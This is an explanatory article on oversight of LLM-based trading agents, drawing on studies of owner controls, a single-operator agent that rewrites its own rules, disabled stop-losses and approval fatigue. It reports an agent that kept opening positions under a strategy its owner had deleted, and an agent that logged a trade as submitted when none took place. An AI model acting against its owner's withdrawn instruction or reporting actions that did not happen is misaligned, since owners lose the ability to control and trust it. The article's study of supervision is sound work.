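Some newer trading agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People in finance disagree about how soon such agents will take over. In November 2026, traders told Risk.net that this was a long way off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion. A month earlier, Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*, Fortune).

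It is hard to predict how a language model will trade from its instructions, unlike predicting a fixed-rule robot's trades from its formula. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same instructions in the same market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept prices close to the asset's value, Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the value before prices recovered.

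Newer models can also give different answers to the same question. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, replayed 280 market situations three times each and required each model to pick a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 per cent of the situations, and two versions of Qwen 3.7 did so in 90 to 95 per cent. The changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the choices, but they make an agent harder to check, because running it again may not reproduce an odd trade.

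### What owners could control

Three further searches of preprints found no controlled experiment in which people supervise trading agents of this kind. The best evidence is observational and comes from Barton and colleagues, who work for DX Research Group, the company that built two platforms where people configure their own agents. The first ran for 21 days in early 2026, with 3,505 accounts trading cryptocurrencies with real money. The second began in June 2026 and mostly uses simulated money. Owners set five sliders, including risk and trading frequency, and can also write instructions.

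These agents are slow by the standards of trading robots. On the first platform, each account averaged about 100 decisions a day but only about four transactions. An owner could reasonably approve four transactions a day, though hardly 100 decisions. The surrounding market, however, could move much faster than any one agent. At one point, the agents together placed 441 purchases of a single token in one minute.

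Barton and colleagues conclude that the settings and software around the model determine its behaviour more than the owner's written instructions do. Their figures only partly support this. Moving the risk slider from its lowest to its highest level raised leverage (the size of a position relative to the money backing it) by only about 1.7, when the typical agent used a leverage of 5. When owners wrote down a specific leverage, the agents followed it closely. On the first platform, the activity slider limited the effect of insistent instructions, but on the second, instructions often overrode the frequency slider. An owner who wants her agent to trade less therefore has to know which control takes priority on her platform.

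In *Dissecting AI Trading*, telling agents to resist particular biases made bubbles smaller, and encouraging the same biases made them larger. But an owner may be unable to take an instruction back. One agent on DX Research Group's second platform opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

Owners' initial choices seem to have mattered a great deal. On the second platform, exchange rules forced the closure of 205 of 6,400 positions because losses had used up too much of the money behind them. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting held about 11 per cent of all positions but accounted for 62 per cent of the forced closures. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents at lower settings was forcibly closed. Owners who chose the highest setting may have differed in other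 ways, so the setting is not necessarily the cause.

### One person supervising one agent

The closest thing to a study of supervision is *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which describes a single agent that trades American shares and options at live prices with simulated money. Software checks the agent's trading rules against the market every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night, the agent reviews the day and proposes changes to its rules. The human operator is the paper's first author.

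For the first two and a half weeks, each of these changes needed the operator's approval. The agent proposed six changes, and the operator approved four and rejected two. The median decision took 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, took 80.7. The agent made its proposals after the market had closed, so a typical delay took up little or no trading time. The same delay would make approval useless for an agent that revised its rules while trading.

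Both rejected proposals were to buy computer chip shares near their current price after a rise. The operator expected another downturn in the industry and preferred to wait. The software's automatic checks had passed both proposals, because they only test whether a change is valid and within the agent's authority. The paper doesn't report returns, so it is unclear whether the operator's judgement was better than the agent's.

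For the next five weeks, the nightly changes took effect automatically within about two minutes. The agent made 56 of them and added 19 new rules. The operator removed 11 of the 19, after a median of eight days. Zhang and Li interpret this as oversight being delayed rather than lost. Eight days is a long time for a bad rule to remain active, although the operator may have removed some rules for other reasons. The comparison between the two periods is also weak because the market changed, and because the operator had built the system, was writing a paper about it, and read the agent's records more carefully than most owners would.

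### Safeguards that were not working

Automatic limits act without waiting for a person, so they should suit fast markets. Barton and colleagues estimated the effect of automatically closing every position on the second platform after a loss of 2 per cent or a gain of 4 per cent. The average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points per position (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.57), mostly because the limits would have prevented very large losses. The agents would still have lost money overall.

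Such limits work only if they are switched on. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions on that platform without their protective orders. All four of AllPath's live strategies once spent days marked as drafts, so the software was not monitoring them and their stop-losses, which sell a falling asset automatically, could not work, yet every screen showed the strategies as normal. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap at Hygentra, their employer, which sells trading agents. A configuration setting stopped positions from being closed automatically from 13 to 25 August 2026, during a move to new infrastructure.

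AllPath's operator discovered the draft strategies by hand. In another case, the broker's system returned a message without an order number, and AllPath recorded the trade as submitted. Five rules that could each fire only once were used up on trades that never took place. No automatic check caught this, and the operator found it by reading the journal. Supervisors who rely on automatic limits still need to check regularly that the limits are active. This work is slower than stopping a robot and easier to forget.

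### Whether supervising an agent erodes the skill to do it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current AI agents make their supervisors worse at supervising. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, and it covers agents in general.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight overloads the user, who has to pursue her own goals while checking the agent's plans, actions and results, which arrive faster than she can read them. As the agent keeps asking for permission, she begins to approve requests without paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. She also gets less practice at the task itself. They connect this to the "irony of automation", a term from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators lose their skills as machines take over routine work and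 are then badly prepared for the emergencies that remain. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train new agents on the approvals of inattentive users.

The trading evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. People in the bubble market and in Pisa were hardly passive, but they traded for three weeks at most, which may be too little time for skills to fade. AllPath's operator was still removing rules after weeks of automatic changes, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one unusually committed person. A proper test would have some people trade by hand for several months while others supervised an agent, then give both groups a faulty agent and compare how quickly they found the fault.

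Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make users pause at important moments and help them regain an overview, along with training, rotation of supervisors and regular practice at the underlying task. AllPath's developers used a similar remedy for the draft strategies, adding a permanent "not monitored" label to every screen. A five-second pause before each order would make a robot that trades every 0.1 seconds pointless, so for such robots the pause has to come earlier, when the owner launches the robot or raises its limits.
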